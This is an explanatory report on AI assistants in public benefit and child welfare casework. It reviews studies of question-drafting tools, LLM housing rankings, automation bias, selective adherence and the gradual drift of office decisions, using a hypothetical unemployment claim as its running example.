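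Suppose an assistant reads Kowal's claim form and the employer's reply and proposes three topics: the quarrel about weekends, her failure to report a safety concern, and night staffing. The adjudicator is busy and picks the second. The assistant drafts a question asking Kowal why she did not report her concerns before she quit, which assumes the employer's account is right. Kowal thinks of "reporting" as filling in a form, so she replies that she didn't think it would do any good. The adjudicator takes this as an admission that she never complained, and denies the claim.

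If the adjudicator had asked whether and how she told anyone at work about being alone at night, she would probably have mentioned the text message to her supervisor. If the adjudicator had asked the employer how many aides were on duty during the two lifts, someone would have checked the rosters. Even her actual answer might support the exception for futile complaints, but only if somebody asked why she thought complaining was useless. The adjudicator could therefore grant or deny the claim on the same law and events, depending on the question. Nobody reading the file would see that an assistant had influenced the result, because it recommended nothing and the adjudicator was free to edit the question.

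### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues built their assistant for unemployment claims because Colorado's adjudicators found writing follow-up questions slow and tedious. Many of them kept a personal "question bank" in a spreadsheet and copied from it. New adjudicators also took a long time to learn what to ask.

The assistant's two models, one for topics and one for questions, were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further on examples of the task. They used small open models because the claims data could not leave the department's own secure computing environment. The department had plenty of questions that adjudicators had sent to claimants and employers, but no instructions of the kind an adjudicator would give an assistant. So the researchers had larger models write, for each set of real questions, an instruction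 that could have produced it. This gave them 46,000 training examples for the model that drafts questions.

They took these examples only from claims handled by adjudicators whom managers had named among the most experienced. That is sensible, but it is also a choice about how the office should use its discretion. If those adjudicators tended to overlook one kind of safety complaint, the assistant would probably learn to overlook it too and pass the habit on to everyone who used it.

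Eight adjudicators took part in the trial. Each worked through ten old claims a week, using the assistant every other week, with the starting condition chosen at random. Because adjudicators differed so much from one another, the researchers compared each person's work with the assistant to the same person's work without it. The 200 claims came from people who had quit their jobs. For each claim, two adjudicators drafted questions with the assistant and two without it. One adjudicator was promoted midway and did not finish, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

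Six members of the department's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared drafts in pairs, without knowing how each was produced, and judged which would be better to send. Some pairs included questions written by the model alone, or the questions the department had sent when the claim was live. In the table, p is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

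| Drafts compared | Reviewers' preference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with assistant / adjudicator alone | No clear difference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Model alone / historical questions | 54% for the model, 31% for the historical (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone / historical questions | 56% for the adjudicator, 26% for the historical (p = 0.001) | 105 |
| Adjudicator with assistant / model alone | Strongly for the adjudicator (p < 0.001) | 202 |

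The assistant did not save appreciable time either. Adjudicators using it were four seconds faster on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.8). It seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, but on complex ones editing the draft used up the time saved. Adjudicators decided to ask follow-up questions on 87% of claims with or without the assistant, so it did not lead them to make enquiries they would otherwise have skipped. But the average questionnaire grew from 3.8 questions to 4.3, so claimants and employers would have had more to answer, with no measurable gain in quality.

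All eight adjudicators still called the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved them time. An agency that had relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought it.

Magesh and colleagues found little sign that the adjudicators trusted the assistant too much or too little. The adjudicators sent its first draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost completely only 1% of the time, and their edits improved it. These results show that they read the drafts, but not that they looked for topics the assistant had failed to suggest, and a missed topic is the mistake that would hurt Kowal.

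### Why the model beat the record but did not help

The model's questions did better than the ones Colorado had originally sent, but adjudicators who used the model did no better than those who worked alone. The unaided adjudicators' drafts also beat the historical questions, so the assistant had to improve on a much higher standard than the department's usual one. The historical questions came from ordinary adjudicators, many of them presumably working through a backlog. The trial participants had volunteered or been chosen by managers, and may have been better than average. They also had no backlog to clear, saw both parties' statements on one screen, and knew that researchers were studying their work.

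Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator under ideal conditions, and would therefore probably improve quality in an overloaded office. The first claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's. The second is plausible but untested. The model's lead over the historical questions rests on 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Some of that lead may come from style, because the researchers had a larger model improve the grammar and specificity of the training questions. Adjudicators under pressure might also edit less than the people in the trial did, and so lose the improvement that came from editing.

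The researchers also suggest that the assistant may reduce differences between adjudicators, but the evidence is very weak because it comes from only two people. After the trial, the researchers separated the two adjudicators who said in a survey that the assistant "often" helped them find new topics from those who said "sometimes" or "rarely". The two asked roughly one more question per claim when they had the assistant, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Their unassisted drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but this gap disappeared when they used the assistant. The result is based on 96 comparisons, but all of them concern the work of these two adjudicators. The researchers describe the pair as possibly less experienced, but they grouped adjudicators by survey answers, not years of service.

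Even a real reduction in variation would not necessarily be an improvement. If everyone asked the same questions, claimants would be treated more equally, but they might all miss out on the same useful question. The trial could not test whether more claimants would have got the right outcome, because nobody sent the questionnaires and so there were no answers on which to base decisions.

The model was also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and the 8-billion-parameter version was the smallest. A current model, even one that a department could run on its own computers, would very likely draft better questions. Whether it would save time is less clear, because adjudicators spent much of theirs steering the draft towards what they considered important, and they may have to do the same with a better model's drafts.

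### Recommending who gets help first

A recommendation leaves the official less to work out than a list of questions. It also goes further than a risk score like Douglas County's, which does not include a course of action for the team. The pressure to use recommendations is strongest where need far exceeds supply. Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most already occupied. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) found that policymakers there were open to AI tools that would help staff match people with housing.

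Pokharel and colleagues tested how language models would rank people for such help. They used questionnaires that homeless people in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024, about matters such as where they slept and whether they had been in hospital. Because models are bad at producing a complete ranking, the researchers repeatedly showed a model two households and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce form of longer-term support. The other would get emergency shelter. After covering about 40% of all possible pairs, they used a statistical method to turn the answers into a single ranking. They did this twice with each of two models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion.

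To compare rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a household's positions in two rankings of n households, and there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The official scores in the last column are the two vulnerability scores used in St. Louis.

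| Group | Households | Llama, first and second run | DeepSeek, first and second run | Models and official scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.07 |

The low agreement between two runs of the same model is the most damaging result, because it is a problem regardless of who one thinks deserves housing. When DeepSeek ranked the young people a second time, their positions bore almost no relation to the first ranking, although nothing about the households had changed. A caseworker who received only one of these lists could not have known this.

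Disagreement with the official scores is harder to interpret. Critics say one of the scores, the VI-SPDAT, is racially biased and oversimplifies people's needs, so a good ranking might well differ from it. The scores are also based on the principle that the most vulnerable households should come first. The prompt mentioned need and available resources but not this principle, so a model that favoured the households likely to benefit most from the housing would have followed its instructions and still ranked households differently from the scores.

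The researchers then checked whether the rankings predicted which households caseworkers had placed in intensive programmes. They measured the probability that a ranking put a household that got a place above one that did not. Random ordering would score 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.52. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than chance. Placements depend heavily on which housing is free, and caseworkers make mistakes, so a ranking that matches their decisions poorly is not necessarily unfair.

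Pokharel and colleagues compared a wider range of models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, but on only ten pairs of households whose data were already public. In one version of the test, the models were given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again. GPT-3.5 almost always gave the better housing to the household at higher risk, while the other seven models tended to favour the one at lower risk. Both policies are defensible, because the first helps those in most danger and the second may get more people permanently housed. But choosing between them is a political decision, and an agency could make it by accident when it picks a model or switches to another.

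The ranking results describe two small models from 2024 or earlier, so they aren't evidence of what models from late 2026 can do. An agency can test whether its own model ranks consistently by having it rank a few hundred closed cases twice. If the order changes much, officials should not see the recommendations. The agency also has to check that a stable order is a good one, because a consistent model can make the same mistake in every case.

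For some benefits, an agency can avoid asking a model for a recommendation. *PeerCoPilot* describes a tool that uses GPT-4 only to extract facts such as age, monthly income and savings, then enters them into formulas that the developers wrote by hand from government eligibility rules. The formulas give the same result for the same facts, and anyone can check them line by line. The result will still be wrong if the model extracts the wrong savings figure or nobody updates the formulas when the rules change. This method works for an income limit, but no such formula could decide whether lifting two residents alone gave Kowal good cause to quit.

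## How officials use the assistant's advice

An assistant's suggestion affects Kowal only through what the adjudicator does with it. Suppose the assistant reads her file and suggests denying the claim because she never complained before she quit, although the file contains her text message to the supervisor. The adjudicator might accept the suggestion, reject it or look further. Researchers studying such choices examine whether the advice was right and what reason the person had to follow it.

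| Response | Meaning | Example from Kowal's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | Following advice for a good reason, such as having checked it | The adjudicator compares the assistant's date for her last shift with the roster and accepts it. |
| Automation bias | Following wrong advice, or not looking further, despite available evidence against it | The adjudicator accepts that she never complained, without opening the text message. |
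| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring correct advice | The assistant points out the exception for futile complaints, and the adjudicator dismisses it because the assistant got a date wrong last week. |
| Selective adherence | Following advice when it matches what one already believes about a person or group, and ignoring it otherwise | An adjudicator who thinks care aides quit lightly accepts suggestions to deny their claims and overrules suggestions to grant them. |

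An official can be justified in relying on an assistant and still make a mistake. If the assistant gets 99 dates in 100 right, an official who accepts its dates will occasionally be wrong, but one who checked them all might have no time left to call the employer. A reviewer also can't tell from a correct decision whether the official checked the advice or approved it without reading it.

Too much and too little reliance on an assistant's advice can occur in the same office. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, cites research in which workers often made less effort as their AI tools improved, and other research in which people abandoned an algorithm after it made minor mistakes.

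### Why people stop checking

Automation bias predates language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation showed that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers call these errors of omission and errors of commission, respectively. Kowal's adjudicator would make an error of omission by never opening a message that the summary left out, and an error of commission by denying the claim because of a false statement in the summary.

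In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks can't watch all of them closely, and if a system has usually been right, checking it seems less urgent than their other work. On this account, automation bias doesn't require laziness or a firm belief that the machine is better. A conscientious adjudicator with 40 open claims may skip the check on one because the other 39 need attention too.

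If this account is right, a heavier workload will also make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises the review as showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load. This is a problem for public agencies, which often buy assistants because their staff have too much to do.

Fluent prose may add to the effect. Okumura points out that language models make their advice more credible by attaching a readable explanation, and that they write about every subject in the same voice. A colleague who is unsure about unemployment law will usually hesitate or suggest asking someone else. But a model's answer about an obscure exception may read exactly like its answer about office hours, so the adjudicator gets no cue to look it up. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the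 same concern about fluent and persuasive text.

Models may also hedge less when someone asks them what to do. Okumura gave four models from 2026 six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. Each model declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of its answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice on the same data. A short request to reconsider restored the caution in at least 71% of cases for every model. The scenarios did not involve casework, and Okumura didn't test how readers responded. But if the pattern holds for benefit claims, an official who asks for a recommendation will get fewer warnings than one who asks what the evidence shows.

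### An experiment with right and wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) controlled the suggestions people received, so they knew which ones were bad and could measure how often people followed them. This experiment is the basis for Nava's claim that its chatbot improves accuracy, and one of the researchers works for Nava.

The 125 participants were caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles, with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits in California, such as whether a client must report a cash gift from a relative as income. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government agencies had made in real cases, and at least two experts in auditing such cases verified each answer. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

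A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 participants also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers had collected correct and incorrect answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in advance and chose which to show, so that between 53% and 100% of the suggestions a participant saw were right.

| Suggestions shown | Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
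|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the low-quality suggestions helped on average, because the caseworkers found the questions so hard without them. Random guessing would have scored 20–25%. But caseworkers with the best suggestions still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, although accepting every suggestion would have got nearly all of them right. This gap was largest on hard questions. Caseworkers without help got 22% of those right. Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got 65% right, so they rejected or overlooked the right answer about a third of the time.

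Gosciak and colleagues report that caseworkers' scores lag behind the chatbot's once it is about 80% accurate and improve little above 90%, which they call an "AI underreliance plateau". The word "plateau" may overstate the pattern, because only 17 people saw medium-quality suggestions and a straight line fits the results about as well. In the researchers' regression, each extra percentage point of chatbot accuracy added roughly 0.6 points to the caseworkers' scores. On that reading, better suggestions keep helping, but caseworkers capture only part of the improvement.

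For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one, so they could compare how people answered the same question with good advice, bad advice and no advice.

| Suggestion shown | Easy questions (4) | Medium questions (11) | Hard questions (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% correct | 54% correct | 22% correct |
| Wrong | 30% correct | 22% correct | 13% correct |
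| Right | 85% correct | 79% correct | 68% correct |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. This is the clearest sign of automation bias in the experiment, since most of these caseworkers would presumably have known the answer without the wrong suggestion. On hard questions, following a wrong suggestion was less clearly a failing, because the caseworkers could not look up the rule and mostly did not know it, so the chatbot's suggestion was often the best evidence they had.

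The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04), and they did not agree with a good chatbot significantly more often than with a poor one. How often someone had accepted earlier suggestions did predict whether they would accept the next one. Too much and too little reliance may therefore have a common cause here. A caseworker who accepts about 70% of suggestions, the average rate participants reported, will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones unless they can tell which is which.

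Inattention does not seem to explain the results. About 37% of participants failed a check that asked them to pick an obviously wrong answer, which suggests that many were reading carelessly, but wrong suggestions on easy questions still reduced accuracy from 79% to 24% among those who passed. People who saw suggestions also spent about as long on each question as those who didn't (37 seconds versus 38).

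The answers to a few questions depended on the client's circumstances. For example, an older client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability cannot. Among caseworkers who passed the attention check, accuracy on these questions was 36% without a suggestion and below 5% with a wrong one. Each participant saw only four of these questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, individual circumstances are what officials have discretion to consider, and an answer that is right for most clients will be hard to recognise as wrong for a particular client.

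The experiment has other limits. These caseworkers help people apply rather than decide claims, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. A government adjudicator who works with one programme every day might catch more errors. The result for easy questions is based on only four questions, and the researchers deliberately chose the most plausible wrong suggestions. Real questions also don't come with four or five possible answers. Nava's actual chatbot correctly answered 85% of a set of the multiple-choice questions, but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended. A caseworker in an office could also check the policy manual if there was time.

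### How a wrong suggestion becomes a wrong decision

These figures can be used to estimate how often an assistant's errors get past the official. Let e be the share of suggestions that are wrong, and c the chance that an official who receives a wrong suggestion still reaches the right answer. The share of all cases in which a wrong suggestion ends in a wrong decision is then:

e × (1 − c)

Suppose an assistant is wrong 15% of the time, and officials respond as the caseworkers did on easy questions, catching about 30% of the wrong suggestions. Out of 1,000 cases, 150 come with a wrong suggestion. The officials catch 45 of these and make the wrong decision in the other 105. People working alone missed a quarter of the easy questions, so about 38 of the 150 decisions would have been wrong anyway. The wrong suggestions therefore cause roughly 67 additional errors.

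A full account must also include the 850 correct suggestions, some of which officials will reject.

| Out of 1,000 cases (rounded) | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision after a wrong suggestion | 105 | 130 |
| Wrong decision after a right suggestion | 124 | 275 |
| Total wrong decisions with the assistant | 230 | 405 |
| Total wrong decisions without it | 250 | 776 |

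On hard questions the assistant nearly halves the number of errors, and most of the remaining ones follow correct advice. On easy questions the gain is so small that a slightly worse assistant would do more harm than good. If h is the officials' accuracy when they work alone, w their accuracy after a wrong suggestion and r their accuracy after a right one, the assistant breaks even when its own accuracy is:

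(h − w) / (r − w)

For the easy questions this is (75.0 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%, but for the hard ones it is only about 17%. An agency that tested its assistant only on hard questions could conclude that it helped a great deal, even though it added errors in routine cases. The calculation assumes that officials accept suggestions at the same rate regardless of the assistant's quality. That was roughly true in the experiment, but participants answered only 45 questions and never learned which answers were right.

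Over months of use, officials may catch a smaller share of the assistant's errors as it improves, because people who rarely find an error stop looking. Improving the assistant can still be worthwhile. If its error rate dropped from 15% to 5% while the share of errors caught fell from 30% to 10%, wrong suggestions would lead to 45 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases instead of 105. But each remaining error would have a 90% chance of reaching a claimant, up from 70%.

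All of this works only for questions that have a right answer, which excludes matters of judgement such as whether Kowal's text message was an attempt to fix the problem. If the assistant suggests that it wasn't and the adjudicator accepts this, Kowal may lose a claim that the same adjudicator would otherwise have granted, and no error rate will include her case.

### Child welfare teams that kept to their own decisions

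Evidence from Douglas County, Colorado, suggests the opposite. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed video recordings of 41 meetings to study how teams there used the score for a child's risk of removal from home. The teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment and spent about 12 minutes on each. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score and others to work without it.

Teams with the score first reviewed the family's history, then read the new report, discussed whether to investigate, and finally opened the score. If the score supported their decision, they said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question such a score. Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores useless. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score the authorities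 would be expected to remove from home, but no team discussed it.

When the score contradicted the team's judgment, the caseworkers usually argued that the score was wrong because it gave too much weight to old history or to a single factor, such as a parent's drinking, or because it did not reflect what they knew about the family. One team declined to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

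Some of these objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a parent had injured a child the day before. Other objections were mistaken, because caseworkers attributed scores to parents' criminal records, such as a drunk driving charge, which the tool did not use either. The county had given everyone three hours of training, but some staff admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

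The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In one, a team was about to drop a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team decided because of a score of 20 to alert colleagues already handling an earlier report about the same child. Both changes made the agency more likely to act. Across the referrals, the researchers found no statistical association between the score and the decision to investigate (p = 0.72).

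Two is a small number, but there were fewer than 207 opportunities, since some of those referrals went to teams without the score. The researchers also recorded the meetings soon after the county introduced the tool, and the teams knew they were being filmed. More importantly, nobody knows whether the teams were right to disagree. Their behaviour was underreliance only if the score was a better guide than the team in the cases where they differed, and one cannot tell that from the transcripts.

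### What could explain the difference

The caseworkers in Los Angeles often gave up correct answers for a chatbot's wrong ones, while the teams in Douglas County rarely changed their minds. The main reason may be when they saw the advice. In Los Angeles, the suggestion appeared with the question, before caseworkers had worked out their own answer. In Douglas County, the teams saw the score after they had explained their reasons to each other and agreed on a decision. It is harder to abandon a view after arguing for it in front of colleagues than to accept a suggestion before forming a view.

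The groups also differed in how much they knew. Without help, the caseworkers in Los Angeles got half the questions wrong. The Douglas County teams were doing their normal job and had information that the tool lacked, so they had more grounds for disagreeing with it. The adjudicators in the Colorado unemployment trial, who edited most of the assistant's drafts, were also experienced in the work.

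The form of the advice also matters. A chatbot suggests an answer and gives a reason for it, but a team given a score of 12 out of 20 gets no reason and must work out whether the number implies that it should investigate. Staff in Douglas County could also dismiss the score because it left out the current report. Newer AI tools that analyse written descriptions of the allegations would remove this reason for disagreeing, which is one of the teams' best, and Eiermann and colleagues ask how staff would respond to such tools.

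Neither study varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each one matters. An AI assistant gives officials a fluent answer, usually before they have decided, as in Los Angeles, but its users know their own programme, as in Douglas County. Officials will probably follow their assistants too readily if timing and form matter most, but if expertise matters most, new staff will be the ones at risk.

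The interviews are more reassuring than the experiment. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow asked street-level staff how they used algorithmic decision tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgement, a smaller group avoided it, and few deferred to it. But people may not know when they have deferred to a mistake, a problem that also applies to the Home Office's interviews about its summary tool.

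### Advice that confirms what an official already believes

The Douglas County teams accepted scores that agreed with them and found fault with those that didn't. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and the officers trusted and followed the ones that fitted their professional intuition. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) similarly reports that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI system's advice on triage if it agreed with expert judgement.

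This can protect claimants, since an official who trusts their own judgement may reject a bad recommendation. But it also makes an assistant least able to correct officials when they are confidently wrong. If the adjudicator already believes that Kowal quit over weekends, the assistant's suggestion to check the night rosters may have little effect.

The tendency to follow advice that matches an existing belief becomes more serious when that belief is a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who named this tendency "selective adherence", tested for it in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm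 than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

A third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but it also remains unclear whether officials show selective adherence under ordinary conditions.

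If officials check the assistant's advice more carefully for some groups than for others, even an assistant that treats all groups alike could lead to unequal decisions. For example, an assistant might wrongly suggest denying 10 out of every 100 valid claims in each of two groups. Officials might look twice at these suggestions for the first group and catch six of the ten, but catch only three for the second group, because denial matches what they expect. Four in 100 valid claimants from the first group would then lose their benefit, compared with seven from the second. A test of the assistant alone would find no bias, so an agency would have to examine how often officials overrule it for each group.

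No published experiment seems to have tested whether officials follow a language model's suggestions selectively. A survey experiment with street-level bureaucrats, registered as *Value alignment in the public sector*, was due to finish in June 2026. It examines how management style and the way an AI system is presented affect reliance on its recommendations. The results may help explain differences between offices, but the experiment does not directly test the role of stereotypes.

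### Remedies and what they cost

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation is one of the better-supported remedies for overreliance, and *Trusting the Tool* summarises the research behind it. But it takes time, because the official has to do the work that the assistant was meant to save. An official who uses the assistant for summaries, for example, would have to read the whole transcript first. Another drawback is that people may then disregard the recommendation. In Douglas County, teams decided first and then kept to their decisions almost regardless of the tool's score, so a child would seldom have benefited when the tool was right and the team was wrong.

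An office could limit the extra work by applying this only to the point that decides a case. Before opening the assistant's suggestion, Kowal's adjudicator might write one line about Kowal's main reason for leaving. That takes a minute, and the line would later show whether the suggestion changed the adjudicator's mind.

Explanations have mixed effects. They can increase overreliance, presumably because giving a reason makes advice more persuasive whether or not the advice is good. They reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, as *Trusting the Tool* also notes. For example, an official can check the statement "She told her supervisor about the night shifts" in seconds if it links to the text message, but checking a paragraph that argues the conditions were not dangerous enough to justify quitting requires weighing the evidence again. Selten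 and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on the police officers' trust in the recommendations.

Quotations from the rules should help for the same reason the link does, and Gosciak and colleagues recommend them. But the earlier research they cite shows only that citations increase the trust people report, and they were still studying whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. The link also helps only if someone opens it, and a busy caseworker may assume that because it is there, they don't need to check it.

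Training is the remedy agencies turn to most readily, but general training seems weak. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions do not prevent it. This fits their account, since telling people to be careful does not give them more attention. Teaching staff where a particular tool fails is more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible mitigations, and Gosciak and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tool made people more accurate only if they understood how well it performed. The agency must first find out where its tool fails, and check again whenever it changes the model. Where caseworkers leave after about 11 months, as in the Home Office, it will also be constantly training new people.

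The assistant can also show a confidence score with each answer. This helps only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored "80%" are right. To check this, an agency needs many past answers that experts have marked, and questions of judgement may have no agreed answer to mark against. Research cited by Gosciak and colleagues found that confidence scores can improve trust without improving accuracy if people and models make similar mistakes. Staff may not use the scores anyway, as the neglected percentages on Douglas County's screen suggest. General warnings about a chatbot's limitations are easier to provide, but there is little evidence that they work, and they may make people distrust correct suggestions too.

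Gosciak and colleagues also suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible. A ban would prevent wrong suggestions on those questions from reaching claimants. It would also remove correct suggestions, which tripled the caseworkers' accuracy on hard questions, and many eligibility questions are hard. Before imposing a ban, an agency would need to know how well its staff answer the consequential questions without help.

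## How an office's decisions can shift without anyone deciding it

An adjudicator who follows bad advice may wrongly deny Kowal's claim. If all 100 adjudicators in her state use the same assistant, a fault in it can affect everyone who quits an unsafe job. Suppose it begins to summarise complaints about short staffing as "dissatisfaction with conditions". Nobody has changed the law or given an instruction, and the adjudicators still edit and sign every decision. But denials rise gradually over the next few months, and some claimants who would have won the year before now lose, whichever adjudicator they get.

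Drift is a gradual change in the pattern of an office's decisions that no law, policy or accountable person ordered. It often starts in the assistant's configuration, the choices that determine how the assistant works, such as the model, version, prompt, sources, defaults and screen layout.

### Where the discretion goes

Software began to move discretion away from frontline officials decades ago. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this in the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also used their discretion badly, for instance by giving a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

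The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, data-entry staff replaced the officials.

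Bovens and Zouridis call the original office a street-level bureaucracy and the computerised one a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, which they saw emerging by 2002, routine cases run from start to finish without an official. The system designers and the lawyers who work with them hold the discretion there, because they decide what a vague term means and how to code it. A Dutch administrative court rejected one such choice, the designers' version of the rules on students' travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis described the whole change as "insidious" because politicians had approved the new rules and the spending on computers but had never openly debated whether they wanted the result.

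An assistant that advises but doesn't decide is closest to the screen-level office. But Bovens and Zouridis expected software to spread most easily where the law has an if/then form, and less easily where officials must weigh several interests. Deciding whether someone had "good cause" for quitting requires weighing, but a language model will still produce advice about it. The people who configure the assistant therefore gain influence over judgements that older software mostly left to officials. Their influence is also harder to examine. The court could compare the travel rule with the statute, but an assistant may treat a single text message as too little to count as a complaint even though its prompt contains no such rule.

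Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research on expert systems, an earlier kind of decision software, which found the most errors where the software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen-level office, which is partly automated, may be only the "third-best option", presumably behind full automation and officials working without such systems.

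Researchers disagree about how much technology narrows frontline officials' discretion. In a 2015 review of the debate, the political scientist Aurélien Buffat distinguished a "curtailment thesis" from an "enablement thesis". The curtailment thesis holds that software takes choices away from officials, as it did in the student grants office. The enablement thesis holds that technology is one influence among several, and that both officials and citizens can use it for their own purposes. The Douglas County case supports the enablement thesis, because child welfare teams there explained away scores they disagreed with.

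Kowal's adjudicator might use an AI assistant to find the exception for futile complaints in seconds, and so have more room to grant her claim. But if every adjudicator looks for exceptions this way, the office will come to apply the ones the assistant finds easily and forget the others.

*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) defines a broader concept, "artificial discretion", as the use of AI to "augment or automate" administrative discretion, which covers advice as well as decisions. It recommends automating tasks that need little discretion, or where the quality of decisions varies widely between officials. Where tasks are less structured or good outcomes are hard to define, it favors AI that supports an official. By that standard, an assistant is the right choice for a claim like Kowal's.

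However, Young and colleagues evaluate one decision task at a time, against what an official would do without AI. An assistant could pass that test and still shift decisions across the whole office, because a slight push towards denial is almost impossible to see in any single case.

### Why a shared error does not cancel out

A hundred officials working without software make many mistakes, but some of these offset each other across the office because one official is too harsh and another too lenient. Mistakes that come from a shared assistant shift decisions in the same direction, so they don't offset each other.

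To see how much this matters, imagine that n officials each decide the same large set of files. An official's error is the gap between that official's grant rate and the correct one. Suppose that these errors are zero on average, that each has variance σ², and that any two officials' errors have correlation ρ (rho), where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The variance of the office's average error combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) shared terms, one for each ordered pair of officials:

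variance = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

Adding officials shrinks the first part, (1 − ρ)/n, but doesn't change the second. The table shows the results for 100 officials whose individual grant rates are typically off by 10 percentage points. This is one standard deviation (σ = 10), the square root of the variance.

| 100 officials | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the office's average error | 0.01σ² | 0.505σ² |
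| Typical error in the office's grant rate | 1.0 point | 7.1 points |
| Typical gap between one official and the office average | 9.9 points | 7.0 points |

When officials' errors are unrelated, the office's grant rate is nearly right even though individual officials are not. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors typically puts that rate seven times as far off. Hiring more people barely helps, since the rate would still typically be off by 7.1 points with 10,000 officials.

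The last row shows the benefit of sharing a tool. Officials' decisions differ less from one another, so a claimant's result depends less on which official gets the file. Magesh and colleagues call such consistency a fundamental tenet of due process, but their evidence that an assistant improves it came from only two adjudicators. Young and colleagues add that software could reduce differences within one person's work, such as those caused by fatigue.

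A good assistant could also reduce σ, which might reduce both kinds of error. Mistakes in a shared tool are also easier to correct, though someone has to notice them first. One repair fixes the tool for everyone, while a manager who wants to change a bad habit among 100 people has to persuade each of them.

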